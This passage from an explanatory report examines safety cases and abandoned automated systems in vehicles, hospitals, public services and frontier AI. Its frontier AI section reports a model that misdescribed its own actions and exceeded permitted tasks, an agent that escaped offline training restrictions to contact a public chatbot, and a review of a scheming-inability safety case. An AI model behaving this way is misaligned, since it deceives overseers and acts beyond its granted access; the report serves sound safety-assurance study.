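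*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) classifies the kinds of doubt that arise about real safety cases. Lists like this help reviewers remember to check for known types of mistake. They help less with new types, and Kelly warns that a familiar structure can stop people thinking about hazards that nobody has yet identified.

Reviewing is also slow and needs expensive experts, so *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues) proposes software to help. Language models make the idea more practical because they can read ordinary prose. A model could compare every claim with the hazard log and list the hazards that are still open, which would have exposed H73. The documents also described a fire suppression system that the bay did not have, and a model could not have detected that error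 from the documents alone. If the developer also used the model to write the case, the model might make the same mistake in both jobs. Before relying on such a tool, a regulator could plant known defects in old safety cases and count how many the model finds and how many false alarms it raises.

### Can confidence be a number?

Some researchers want to calculate how confident a reviewer should be in a safety case. A typical method scores each piece of evidence and combines the scores up the tree into a score for the top claim. Graydon and Holloway tested such methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* and found that the methods can produce implausible results. They knew of little evidence that any of them would be trustworthy in practice. Proponents usually offered one example with a plausible answer, and seldom ran a controlled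 experiment or checked the method against past cases.

A made-up example shows how a calculation can go wrong. A safety case covers 50 hazards, and the top claim is that the developer has controlled all of them. The reviewer is 99% confident about 49 hazards but only 10% confident about the last, a fuel fire. A method that takes the average gives:

(49 × 0.99 + 0.10) / 50 ≈ 0.97

The top claim is false if even one of the 50 hazards is uncontrolled, so the reviewer can't be more confident in it than in the control of the fuel fire, which is 10%. The average of 97% is therefore far too high. If the hazards are independent, the correct figure is 0.99⁴⁹ × 0.10, or about 6%. Averaging also rewards a developer for adding trivial hazards to the list, since each one with a high score reduces the fire's effect on the average.

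Multiplying the scores avoids this mistake but creates others. The scores aren't independent if the reviewer made the same wrong assumption about every hazard, and no formula can account for a hazard that nobody listed. Measured failure rates aren't affected in the same way. The shuttle's limit of 7 late detections in a million can be checked against recordings, but a reviewer's score of 99% may be based on little more than intuition.

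### Assurance 2.0

In *Assurance 2.0: A Manifesto* (2020), the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a stricter way to build and judge safety cases. It uses the five kinds of step and the side claims in Bloomfield and colleagues' templates. Its standard for accepting a case is indefeasibility, meaning the assessor must be confident that no credible new information would overturn the conclusion. The people writing a case must therefore record defeaters and either answer each one or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

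Assessors check that the argument is logically sound before they consider probabilities. The case with 50 hazards would fail this check because nobody has good grounds for the claim about the fuel fire, so assessors would never get to its average score.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence that distinguishes a true claim from a false one. They suggest measures of how well it does so, including one that philosophers of science developed:

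(a − b) / (a + b)

Here a is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and b is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. The result is 1 if the evidence could occur only when the claim is true, and 0 if it is equally likely either way.

For example, the shuttle's 200 successful test stops hardly support the failure rate claimed in its safety case. If the brakes fall short in 2 stops per million, as claimed, the chance of 200 successes is 99.96%. If they fall short once in 10,000 stops, 50 times as often, the chance is still 98%. The measure is therefore only about 0.01.

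Assurance 2.0 makes it harder to hide an unsupported step, but people still have to think of the defeaters and judge which new information is credible. The Nimrod team could have followed Assurance 2.0's rules and still written "no defeaters found". A reviewer therefore needs to check the records, talk to the staff and inspect the machine, as well as read the argument.

### Ten questions for a reviewer

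A reviewer with little time should choose the hazard that could kill the most people and trace it from the top claim to the original test results. The questions below are based on the failures described above and on defects the Military Aviation Authority has reported in other British safety cases, such as unjustified assumptions and neglect of human factors.

1. What exactly does the developer claim, for which version of the system, and under what conditions?
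2. Which hazards are still open, and who has accepted the others?
3. Do the people who operate and maintain the system recognise the description of it?
4. If all the evidence is correct, does the claim follow?
5. How likely would the same evidence be if the claim were false?
6. What do the averages hide?
7. Does each safeguard exist, and has anyone tested it under realistic conditions?
8. Which assumptions does the argument depend on, and what happens if one is wrong?
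9. What is the best evidence against the claim, and where did the team look for it?
10. What did the independent reviewer read, and could that person have stopped the launch?

Reviewers can check a safety case with a simple test from the Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log*. The entry for each hazard should either recommend further action or formally record why the remaining risk is acceptable.

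The following argument for an imaginary driverless delivery vehicle, the D1, is deliberately flawed.

> The D1 delivers groceries on the streets of a small town. It carries no passengers and never exceeds 20 mph, so it is safe. Our engineers identified 60 hazards and have acceptably mitigated all of them, as the hazard log shows. They developed the software in accordance with ISO 26262, which confirms that it will not injure pedestrians. The D1 has driven 40,000 miles without injuring anyone, so it is safer than a human driver. Its camera network detects 99% of pedestrians. In difficult situations, a remote operator takes control and prevents a collision. We know of no reason to doubt these claims. An independent consultant reviewed this safety case and raised no objections. Our average confidence across all the hazards is 97%.

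The reviewer asks for the hazard log, the test records and the consultant's contract, then spends a day with the staff who load the vehicles. The table lists the results in the order of the ten questions.

| Subject | Defect | Evidence that would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Safe" has no limit, and the argument ignores people outside the vehicle | A limit on collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, for a stated software version and operational design domain |
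| Open hazards | Five are open, including the D1 pulling away while a child reaches into its hatch | Tests showing that it stays still while anyone is at the hatch |
| Staff knowledge | Loaders often tape over the hatch sensor because it jams | A redesigned sensor, and checks that loaders leave it uncovered |
| Reasoning | ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, but a working network can still miss a pedestrian | Detection tests in low sun, rain and darkness |
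| Strength of evidence | Human drivers would average about 0.15 injury crashes in 40,000 miles, so most would also have a clean record | About 0.8 million miles without an injury crash, or validated simulation of dangerous encounters |
| Averages | The 99% comes mostly from midday images, and the 97% hides a score of 10% for the hatch | Missed people counted separately by lighting, age and clothing, and a separate decision on each serious hazard |
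| Safeguards | Nobody has timed the remote operators, and the D1 travels 18 metres in two seconds at 20 mph | Timed drills with many vehicles asking for help at once, and proof that the D1 can stop without help |
| Assumptions | A fully loaded D1 reached 26 mph on the town's steepest hill | Speed and braking tests on that hill with a full load |
| Counter-evidence | Safety drivers braked for pedestrians 14 times during the 40,000 miles | A simulation of what the D1 would have done each time, and a search of the other test records |
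| Independent review | The consultant read only a 20-page summary and earned a bonus for approval | A new review with full access, a fixed fee and the power to refuse approval |

The injury figures use the human crash rate in Waymo's main operating areas, so a small town would need its own benchmark. The developer could fix some of the defects within days, for example by timing the remote operators. Driving 0.8 million miles would take a small fleet years, so simulation and a cautious first service are more realistic.

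The reviewer should refuse approval until the developer has corrected the hatch fault, even if the answers to the other questions are satisfactory. The developer has already identified the hazard, the loaders are disabling the sensor meant to control it, and a child could reach into the vehicle on its first day of service.

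## Does the same happen in medicine, public services and frontier AI?

Hospitals, government agencies and AI companies have also abandoned or withheld automated systems. Some of these systems failed in ways that driverless cars have, such as performing worse in a new place than the developer's own tests suggested. But hospitals and agencies have often relied on a system before any outsider had tested it. Frontier AI developers, which build the most capable general models, can't define the conditions of use as narrowly as a robotaxi company can.

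### MD Anderson and IBM Watson

MD Anderson, a University of Texas cancer hospital in Houston, signed its first contract with IBM in June 2012 to use the Watson AI system to advise doctors on treatment and match patients with clinical trials. The hospital spent $62.1 million on the project in four years but never put the system into clinical use, according to *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (McCallion, 2017). Becker's Hospital Review reported that MD Anderson put the project on hold in late 2016 and looked for contractors to replace IBM. By February 2017, The Cancer Letter was calling the project abandoned, in *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017).

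University auditors examined how the hospital had bought the system, and The Medical Republic's *When it comes to medical care, the dreams of artificial intelligence* describes their findings in detail. MD Anderson had awarded only one of seven service agreements through competition. Lynda Chin, who led the project, didn't regard it as an IT project, so it bypassed the university's usual IT controls. Staff paid some invoices in full whether or not the contractor had delivered. The auditors sampled ten invoices and found evidence of proper review and approval for two. The consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers received about $23 million, more than a third of the total.

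Engadget (2017) reported that the project's focus also moved from leukaemia to lung cancer, and that the hospital's new medical records software was incompatible with Watson, which left the system with out-of-date information. A safety case would have had to name the disease and the source of the records, so the team would have had to re-examine the case after either change.

It is unclear how often Watson's advice was right. The auditors said their results were not an opinion on the system's "scientific basis or functional capabilities". IBM called the project a success that MD Anderson could probably have deployed. Engadget reported that the audit described Watson as "not ready", but that doctors were impressed.

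Dinsmore, in *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, suggests another obstacle. To use the system, other hospitals would have had to upload confidential patient records to IBM's cloud, and he thinks they refused. This is a blogger's guess, but MD Anderson could have checked this by asking a few hospitals before it spent most of the money.

IBM also sold a separate product, Watson for Oncology, which *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* describes as a collection of treatment guidelines and specialists' knowledge with limited machine learning. In 26 studies, its recommendations agreed with those of hospital teams between 23% and 96% of the time. Agreement tended to be lower where hospitals couldn't get the recommended treatments, so low agreement doesn't prove that the software was wrong. But *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible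 AI in healthcare* summarises STAT News reporting that internal reviews at IBM had called some recommendations unsafe or incorrect. IBM disputed parts of that reporting and sold its Watson Health business in 2022.

Watson predates today's language models, so its history is poor evidence of how well those models would advise a cancer doctor. The hospital's purchasing mistakes are more relevant to current projects.

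### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, has had more commercial success with a model that outside researchers found performed badly. The model warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It was a simple regression formula whose weights were learned from past patients' data and then stayed fixed.

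In 2021 a team led by Andrew Wong at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on the records of nearly 28,000 patients at the university's hospital. The researchers checked the model's past scores against the records of which patients had developed sepsis. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model caught 33% of the patients with sepsis, and that only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

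The researchers also measured discrimination, which is how well the model separates patients who develop sepsis from those who don't. The usual measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

Michigan was not an exception. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies and found 0.65, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. Results at individual sites ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. One possible reason the outside results were lower is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when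 they already suspect an infection, so the model's predictions partly reflected their existing judgement.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train further on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, using scores the model had produced while in service. It outperformed the first version in all four. To compare the systems, the researchers set a threshold for each so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the test.

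| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The scores don't mean the same thing in every hospital. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss more than 40% of the cases in the test. Each hospital therefore has to validate the model on its own patients, just as a robotaxi company needs new evidence for a new city.

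Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who already met the definition of sepsis by the end of that hour. At Michigan this removed 30% of the cases. The model caught 60% of the rest, or about 42% of all sepsis cases at the hospital. Doctors may easily recognise some of the patients who arrive with sepsis, but a hospital that reads only the 60% figure will expect too much of the software.

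False alarms remain common because most patients don't have sepsis. Out of 1,000 Michigan patients in the test, about 41 developed it. The model flagged 25 of them, along with about 163 others. It also produces a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. Staff who responded to every alert would check 24 to 69 alerts, depending on the hospital, to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours. *Transforming sepsis management* gives a figure of about 109 for the first version at Michigan.

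Among the cases it caught, the new version typically raised an alert between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before doctors first acted on a suspicion of sepsis. Earlier alerts could be valuable, but Wong and colleagues measured predictions and did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

Despite the poor results, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, compared with 95 using the second. The cases it misses might do no harm if doctors look for sepsis just as carefully when the screen shows no warning. A hospital should test that assumption by measuring what its staff do. The same test applies to the similar assumption that Uber's self-driving unit made about its operator in Tempe.

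### Cancelled systems in public services

Governments use automated systems to look for benefit fraud, calculate payments and decide whom to inspect. *Automating Public Services* (2022), from the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, examines dozens of systems that public bodies in several countries cancelled. Agencies often cancelled a system because they had decided it didn't work well enough. Others did so after a lawsuit, a public campaign or critical press reports, and many cancellations had more than one of these causes.

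*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examines how such pressure builds and finds a common sequence in 40 cases where the owner shut a system down. Somebody notices a harm, works out how the system causes it and makes it public. Critics and the system's owner then argue about it until the owner decides what to do. The steps can repeat, for instance when the owner first offers a small correction.

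Neither study can show how often public systems fail, because unreported cancellations are unlikely to be in their samples. Johnson and colleagues also counted only systems whose owners stopped them because of actual or possible harm, so their results can't show that harm matters more to public services than it did to the sponsors of driverless cars, who mostly talked about money.

Several of the best-known failures had no learned component. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme compared people's benefit claims with their annual income from tax records. It spread that income evenly across the year and demanded money back from anyone who appeared to have earned too much while receiving benefits. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half. The scheme would assign them an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the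 thirteen in which they earned nothing.

The software did what officials had specified, but the rule was wrong. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that this kind of averaging did not fit the law. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was invalid, and in 2020 it agreed to repay A$721 million. A reviewer asking for the best evidence against the scheme's main claim should have been given the lawyers' advice.

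England's exam regulator also used a written formula in August 2020, after the pandemic had stopped exams. The formula combined teachers' rankings of their pupils with each school's past results. It kept the national distribution of grades close to earlier years, but a brilliant pupil at a school with poor past results could receive a lower grade than she would probably have earned. The government dropped the calculated grades four days after publishing them.

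The Dutch tax authority, by contrast, did use a learned model to select childcare benefit claims for extra checks. One of its risk indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The model's part in the wider benefits scandal is hard to separate from that of the officials, who demanded full repayment from families over small errors.

Stopping a public system doesn't correct the errors it has already made. Australia had to find and repay hundreds of thousands of people, some of whom had lived with the debt for years. A robotaxi company can also owe compensation after a crash, but it doesn't usually have to review every past ride.

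### OpenAI shelves a model

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in internal tests of what OpenAI calls deceptive behaviour. In some tests it gave inaccurate accounts of its own actions, and it also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

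The new model was better in another respect. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had reduced "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. Uber's engineers faced a comparable choice. They delayed emergency braking to avoid false alarms and released the software onto public roads with that dangerous setting.

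OpenAI cancelled one release but not the programme. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the company planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6. The closest equivalent in driverless cars is Waymo's Safety Board refusing to approve a software version. OpenAI cancelled the release just before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially useful, which suggests that the test results significantly influenced the decision. But the company was also facing a lawsuit and public criticism over earlier incidents, so the tests may not have been the only reason. The press reports contain no failure rates or numerical limits, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short.

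OpenAI had paused training a few days earlier for a different reason. On 20 September an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, got around restrictions meant to keep it offline during training, then contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Mint notes that the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra. Training was still paused when OpenAI shelved that model, according to Asianet Newsable.

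During a cybersecurity test that summer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A safety case written just before release would have come too late for either incident. The developer needed an argument that the tests themselves were safe, as Uber did for its test cars. For the September run, that argument would have included a claim such as "if an agent reaches the internet, staff stop it before it can do serious harm", and the two and a half hours would have been evidence about that claim.

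Florida's attorney general has asked a court to bar OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety checks. An order limited to deployment would not cover incidents during training.

### What was DeepMind's safety case for?

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers examined the argument using Assurance 2.0, the method that Bloomfield and Rushby proposed. They published their results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

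Even after studying DeepMind's safety policy and the model's published description, the reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as exploratory research. DeepMind could have clarified this in a sentence. The purpose affects how a reader should judge the safety case, because researchers can leave a term vague while they try out a method, but a company that relies on the argument to release a model needs to define it.

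The reviewers also had trouble establishing the scope of DeepMind's safety case. It did not define "severe harm", so they defined it themselves as more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The case did not make clear whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. It covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

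The reviewers also questioned one of the argument's main premises. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from causing severe harm, so an AI would need to be as good at concealment as those humans to cause it. The reviewers cited two accidents in which nobody had to hide anything. In 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

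The Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion, so the CrowdStrike outage is the better example. Both incidents weaken the premise that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm, though they were mistakes and don't show that a scheming AI could cause such harm.

A safety case of this kind may also soon stop being valid. It relies on the model being bad at certain things, including understanding its own situation, but the reviewers point out that developers want to improve some of those abilities because they make the product more useful. Brake wear can also invalidate a shuttle's safety case, but the company isn't causing that wear on purpose.

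The review took about four person-months of work, spread over three months. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, so some of the documents they criticised as missing may have existed privately. A company could easily spare four person-months for each major model, but a three-month review would delay a release unless it started during development. The review was possible only because DeepMind had published its argument, which the reviewers praised as unusually clear.

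Most developers have promised less outside scrutiny than this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and most used phrases such as "may consider" when discussing a pause. The scores measure written promises, and a company may do more than it promises. SaferAI, the organisation behind the scoring, also took part in the DeepMind review, so the two are not fully independent.

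California now requires large frontier developers to publish such policies and can fine them up to $1 million for not following them. This gives companies a reason to word their policies vaguely, because a promise to "consider" a pause is very hard to break.

### Which lessons from vehicles transfer?

The table compares the four fields on conditions that make a safety case easier to write, check and act on.

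| Field | Can the developer define the conditions of use? | Can anyone count the harm? | Who reviews it independently? | How easily can someone withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicles | Yes, by road, speed, weather and area | Injuries within months for a large fleet, deaths only over years | An authority before sale in Europe; US federal law requires nobody | The company can park the fleet, but loses its income |
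| Hospital prediction models | Mostly, by hospital, patient group and purpose | Missed cases and false alarms, but seldom the resulting deaths | Outside researchers, often after hospitals have adopted the model | A hospital can switch off the alerts, though many kept a weak model |
| Public services | Yes, because each system makes a particular kind of decision | Wrong decisions, if someone rechecks them | Courts, auditors and journalists, usually after the harm | An agency can stop new decisions but must correct the old ones |
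| Frontier AI | Only partly, because users find new tasks | Frequent misbehaviour in tests, but not rare disasters | Mostly volunteers, with whatever access the developer gives them | A company can shut down a model it hosts, but can't recall one that others have downloaded |

Hospitals could adopt most of the methods used for vehicles. A hospital's safety case for a sepsis model would name the wards and patients it covers, set limits on missed cases and false alarms, and include the nurses who answer the alerts. Staff could run the model silently for a few months first, comparing its scores with what happened to the patients. They would repeat the test after updating the model or changing the records software.

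Agencies need to check whether the rule is lawful as well as whether the software follows it. They could test a fraud detection system on a random sample of past claims, with experienced staff deciding each one independently. If the system disagrees with the staff on 200 out of 1,000 claims, they should find out why before sending any letters. They should also give claimants an easy way to appeal, since claimants often know about an error long before the agency does.

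Frontier developers can borrow the practice of approving each version separately. GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than its predecessor and worse at staying within limits, so approval of one model can't carry over to the next. Developers can also restrict a single function, as California did with Waymo's freeway driving. For example, turning off a model's tools prevents it from acting on other computers but still lets it answer questions.

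The mileage calculations work poorly for frontier AI. A developer using the same statistical rule would need about 300 years without a severe AI incident to show that such incidents happen less than once a century, and the model would be obsolete long before then. Smaller events, such as an agent exceeding its permissions, are common enough to count, but the developer would still have to argue that the safeguards against them also prevent rare disasters.

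The careful-driver standard has no obvious equivalent for a general model either. Researchers can compare a sepsis model with doctors because both have the same task, recognising sepsis. A frontier model may write software and answer medical questions, and no single professional is a suitable benchmark for both.

Limits on use are also less dependable for an AI agent than for a car. A Waymo that enters a closed lane is still on a street the company has mapped, where its engineers have some idea of what it could hit. An agent that gets around its internet restrictions can reach computers the hazard analysis didn't cover. So its developer can't rely on the stated conditions of use to limit the harm, and needs separate evidence that the barriers enforcing those conditions will hold.

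## When should a programme be stopped?

A failed safety case settles only whether this version may be deployed. That decision is easy to confuse with two others, whether anyone should go on developing the technology and whether the present sponsor should pay for it. The developer may be able to correct the fault within a month, as Cruise did with its post-collision software, or the fault may show that the whole design is wrong. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it kept the underlying model for later versions, so it had judged only that one version unfit for release.

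Development can also continue after its original sponsor withdraws. When Uber stopped funding its self-driving unit, Aurora continued the work with the same people and software. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, called running a robotaxi fleet "not our core business", according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). That is a reason for a carmaker to stop, but a taxi company could still decide to buy the same cars. It may also be right to stop a programme with an excellent safety case if too few people would pay for the rides.

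### What is another year worth?

Suppose a programme costs $2 billion a year, about what GM was spending on Cruise, and success would be worth $15 billion to its sponsor. Let p be the chance that the programme succeeds in the coming year. If conditions stay the same from year to year, the sponsor should continue only when:

p × 15 > 2

So p must exceed about 13%. An unsuccessful year leaves the sponsor with the same choice as before, so if one more year isn't worth paying for, several more aren't either. Success takes 1/p years on average, so the whole programme is worth 15 − 2/p billion dollars. That is a gain of $5 billion if p is 20% and a loss of $5 billion if p is 10%.

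A sponsor that has spent $10 billion should make the same choice as one that has spent nothing if both face the same p, cost and prize. Past spending matters only through what it produced, such as working software that raises p or a business that somebody would buy. If the sponsor could sell the programme for $1 billion now or a year from now, p would have to exceed about 14% to justify continuing.

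New information can change any of the three numbers. The figures below are made up.

| Event | Yearly cost | Prize | p | p × prize | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $2 billion | $15 billion | 20% | $3 billion | Continue |
| A failed test exposes a basic design fault | $2 billion | $15 billion | 12% | $1.8 billion | Stop |
| A rival opens first and takes the best cities | $2 billion | $9 billion | 20% | $1.8 billion | Stop |
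| The sponsor gives up freeways | $1.5 billion | $10 billion | 25% | $2.5 billion | Continue |

A rival's success can also raise p, because it shows that the problem can be solved and trains engineers whom others can hire. If p rose to 25% in the third case, the expected gain would be $2.25 billion and the sponsor should continue. Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) helps only if it reduces the cost or the difficulty by more than it reduces the market.

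The simple rule can end a programme too early when the sponsor would learn something from another year. Suppose the sponsor thinks the design is equally likely to be sound, with a yearly chance of success, p, of 20%, or hopeless. The average chance of success this year is 10%, which is too low to justify continuing under the simple rule. But a year of testing would also show which kind of design the sponsor has. The 10% chance of immediate success is worth $1.5 billion on average. The sponsor also has a 40% chance of learning that the design is sound but unfinished, which would leave a programme worth $5 billion and so adds $2 billion on average. The year is therefore worth $3.5 billion and costs $2 billion. This holds only if the sponsor would stop on learning that the design is hopeless.

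### Forecasting from comparable projects

The hard part is estimating p, and the programme's own staff are poorly placed to do it. They know their plan in detail and tend to imagine it going well. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, recommends starting from what happened to other people's plans. His method, which *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) calls reference class forecasting, has three steps:

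1. Choose a class of similar past projects.
2. Find the distribution of their overruns against the original plans.
3. Place the new project in that distribution, adjusting for any real differences.

Suppose a team promises success in four years at a cost of $8 billion, for a return of $15 billion. Among 20 comparable programmes, half took at least 1.75 times as long as planned, and four took more than 2.5 times as long. At the same rate of spending, the sponsor has about an even chance of needing at least seven years and $14 billion, which would leave a profit of at most $1 billion, and a one-in-five chance of needing more than ten years and $20 billion. Planners first used this method of forecasting from comparable projects in 2004, for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters expected to spend £320 million, but earlier rail projects suggested they would need a budget of about £400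 million to keep the risk of an overrun to at most one in five.

Flyvbjerg distinguishes optimism, which is self-deception, from strategic misrepresentation, which is lying to win money or approval. In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) he proposes that optimism is the main bias in small projects and misrepresentation in large ones that senior managers care about. It's hard to tell the two apart from outside, and executives who promised robotaxis by 2020 may have believed it. A table of past overruns can correct an honest optimist's forecast, but a manager who is exaggerating will choose flattering comparison projects and then argue that this one is better still. Someone who gains nothing from approval should therefore choose the comparison projects and control any adjustments for how this one differs.

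Driverless taxis are a difficult case because hardly any programme has finished. Waymo alone can't supply a distribution, and a reference class of only finished programmes would give overly optimistic estimates. If 20 programmes finished and sponsors cancelled 12 others, the overrun figures leave out the worst results, and the chance of finishing was only 20 in 32. The seven programmes whose costs appear earlier are biased the other way, since most were included because they ended.

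A wider reference class contains more projects, but they are less like the new one. Even for an ordinary class, average overruns vary with who collected the data. *Double Whammy* (2013), a paper on IT projects, lists a 2003 survey of 421 projects with average overruns of 18% in cost and 23% in time. The 2006 figures from the Standish Group, a research firm, were 47% and 72%. Nuclear waste storage has a similar shortage of finished projects, and *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) still attempts a numerical forecast.

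A sponsor can reasonably split the programme by what causes delay and compare each part with its own reference class of past projects. Vehicle production can be compared with carmakers' long records of setting up factories. Getting a learned system through its safety case might be compared with new medical devices or aircraft software, whose developers also have to convince an outsider. The sponsor can then try several classes and see whether its decision changes. If every plausible class predicts a loss, it doesn't matter which one is best. If only some do, the sponsor should commit less money at a time.

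A programme's projected revenue needs as much scepticism as its schedule. Reuters reports that in 2023 Barra said Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. GM gave up on the business in 2024.

### Do 80% of AI projects fail?

A sponsor without good comparisons may turn to a general failure rate. People often attribute the best-known claim, that 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other technology projects, to a 2024 RAND study, but ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* makes clear that RAND was citing other research. Bojinov (2023) had already written in *Keep Your AI Projects on Track* that "some estimates" put the rate as high as 80%, almost double that of corporate IT projects a decade earlier, without naming a source. It isn't clear whether RAND relied on him, and no measurement has been found to support either statement.

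Similar figures were already circulating, but they described different things. The research and advisory company Gartner (2018) predicted that through 2022, 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in data, algorithms or teams. A white paper restated this as "85% of Artificial Intelligence projects FAIL". International Institute for Analytics' *On AI, Deflate Both the Positive and Negative Hype* objects that Gartner gave no data for its prediction and that nobody had studied even a systematic sample of AI projects. *A survey study of success factors in data science projects* (2022) repeats VentureBeat's figure that 87% of data science projects never reach production and Gartner's prediction that 80% of analytics insights would fail to deliver business outcomes. A Gartner survey (2022) found that an average of 54% of AI projects got from pilot to production, which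 is hard to reconcile with a failure rate above 80% unless most failures came before the pilot or after launch.

*An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (Kahn, 2025) describes how the report drove down technology shares. Rob Wiblin, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, later showed that the 95% included companies that had never run a pilot. About 20% of the organisations had piloted a custom AI tool and 5% had put one into successful use, so a quarter of those that tried had succeeded. The 5% apparently came from 52 interviews, which would be two or three companies.

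RAND's own work is more informative about causes than about rates. For RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, researchers interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers in industry and academia. They found five main causes:

- leaders who misunderstood or miscommunicated the problem
- inadequate data
- staff who chased the newest technology
- too little investment in infrastructure
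- problems that were too hard for current AI

In one example, managers ask for a model to set a product's price. They need the price with the best profit margin, but the engineers build a model that finds the price that sells the most items. *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (2026) reports that 84% of the industry interviewees named leadership as the primary cause of failure, and counts only the last of the five causes as a technical limitation.

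That 84% is a share of people, not of projects. Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* points out that the sample was small and that most interviewees were engineers without management roles, who may be quick to blame their bosses. RAND also asked about failures without a comparison group of successes, so the study can't show that successful projects had better leaders. The leadership explanation fits MD Anderson's Watson project, which switched to a different disease partway through, better than it fits robotaxis, where nobody misunderstood the goal and the technology was the obstacle.

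The 80% figure supports only the conclusion that many AI projects disappoint the people who pay for them. It can't be used as an estimate of p. A sponsor that took it to mean a 20% chance of success in the coming year would continue the $2 billion programme, but one that took it to mean a 20% chance within five years, or about 4% a year, would stop.

### Readiness levels and stage gates

Engineers often report progress as a technology readiness level, on a scale that NASA devised. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principles. At level 6, a prototype has worked in a relevant environment, at level 7 it has worked in the actual operating environment, and at level 9 the finished system has worked in service. The level shows the hardest kind of test the technology has passed, but not how much the next level will cost, how likely the team is to reach it, or how much risk remains.

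A system's level also depends on its environment. Waymo's system has a good claim to level 9 on surface streets in Phoenix, but its cars have repeatedly driven into closed lanes on freeways, and London has different signs and traffic on the left. Safety cases are also limited to particular environments, as Loba and colleagues note. A programme should therefore report a level for each operational design domain (ODD) and list the differences between them, because a sponsor who sees a single 9 may think that expansion only requires buying more cars.

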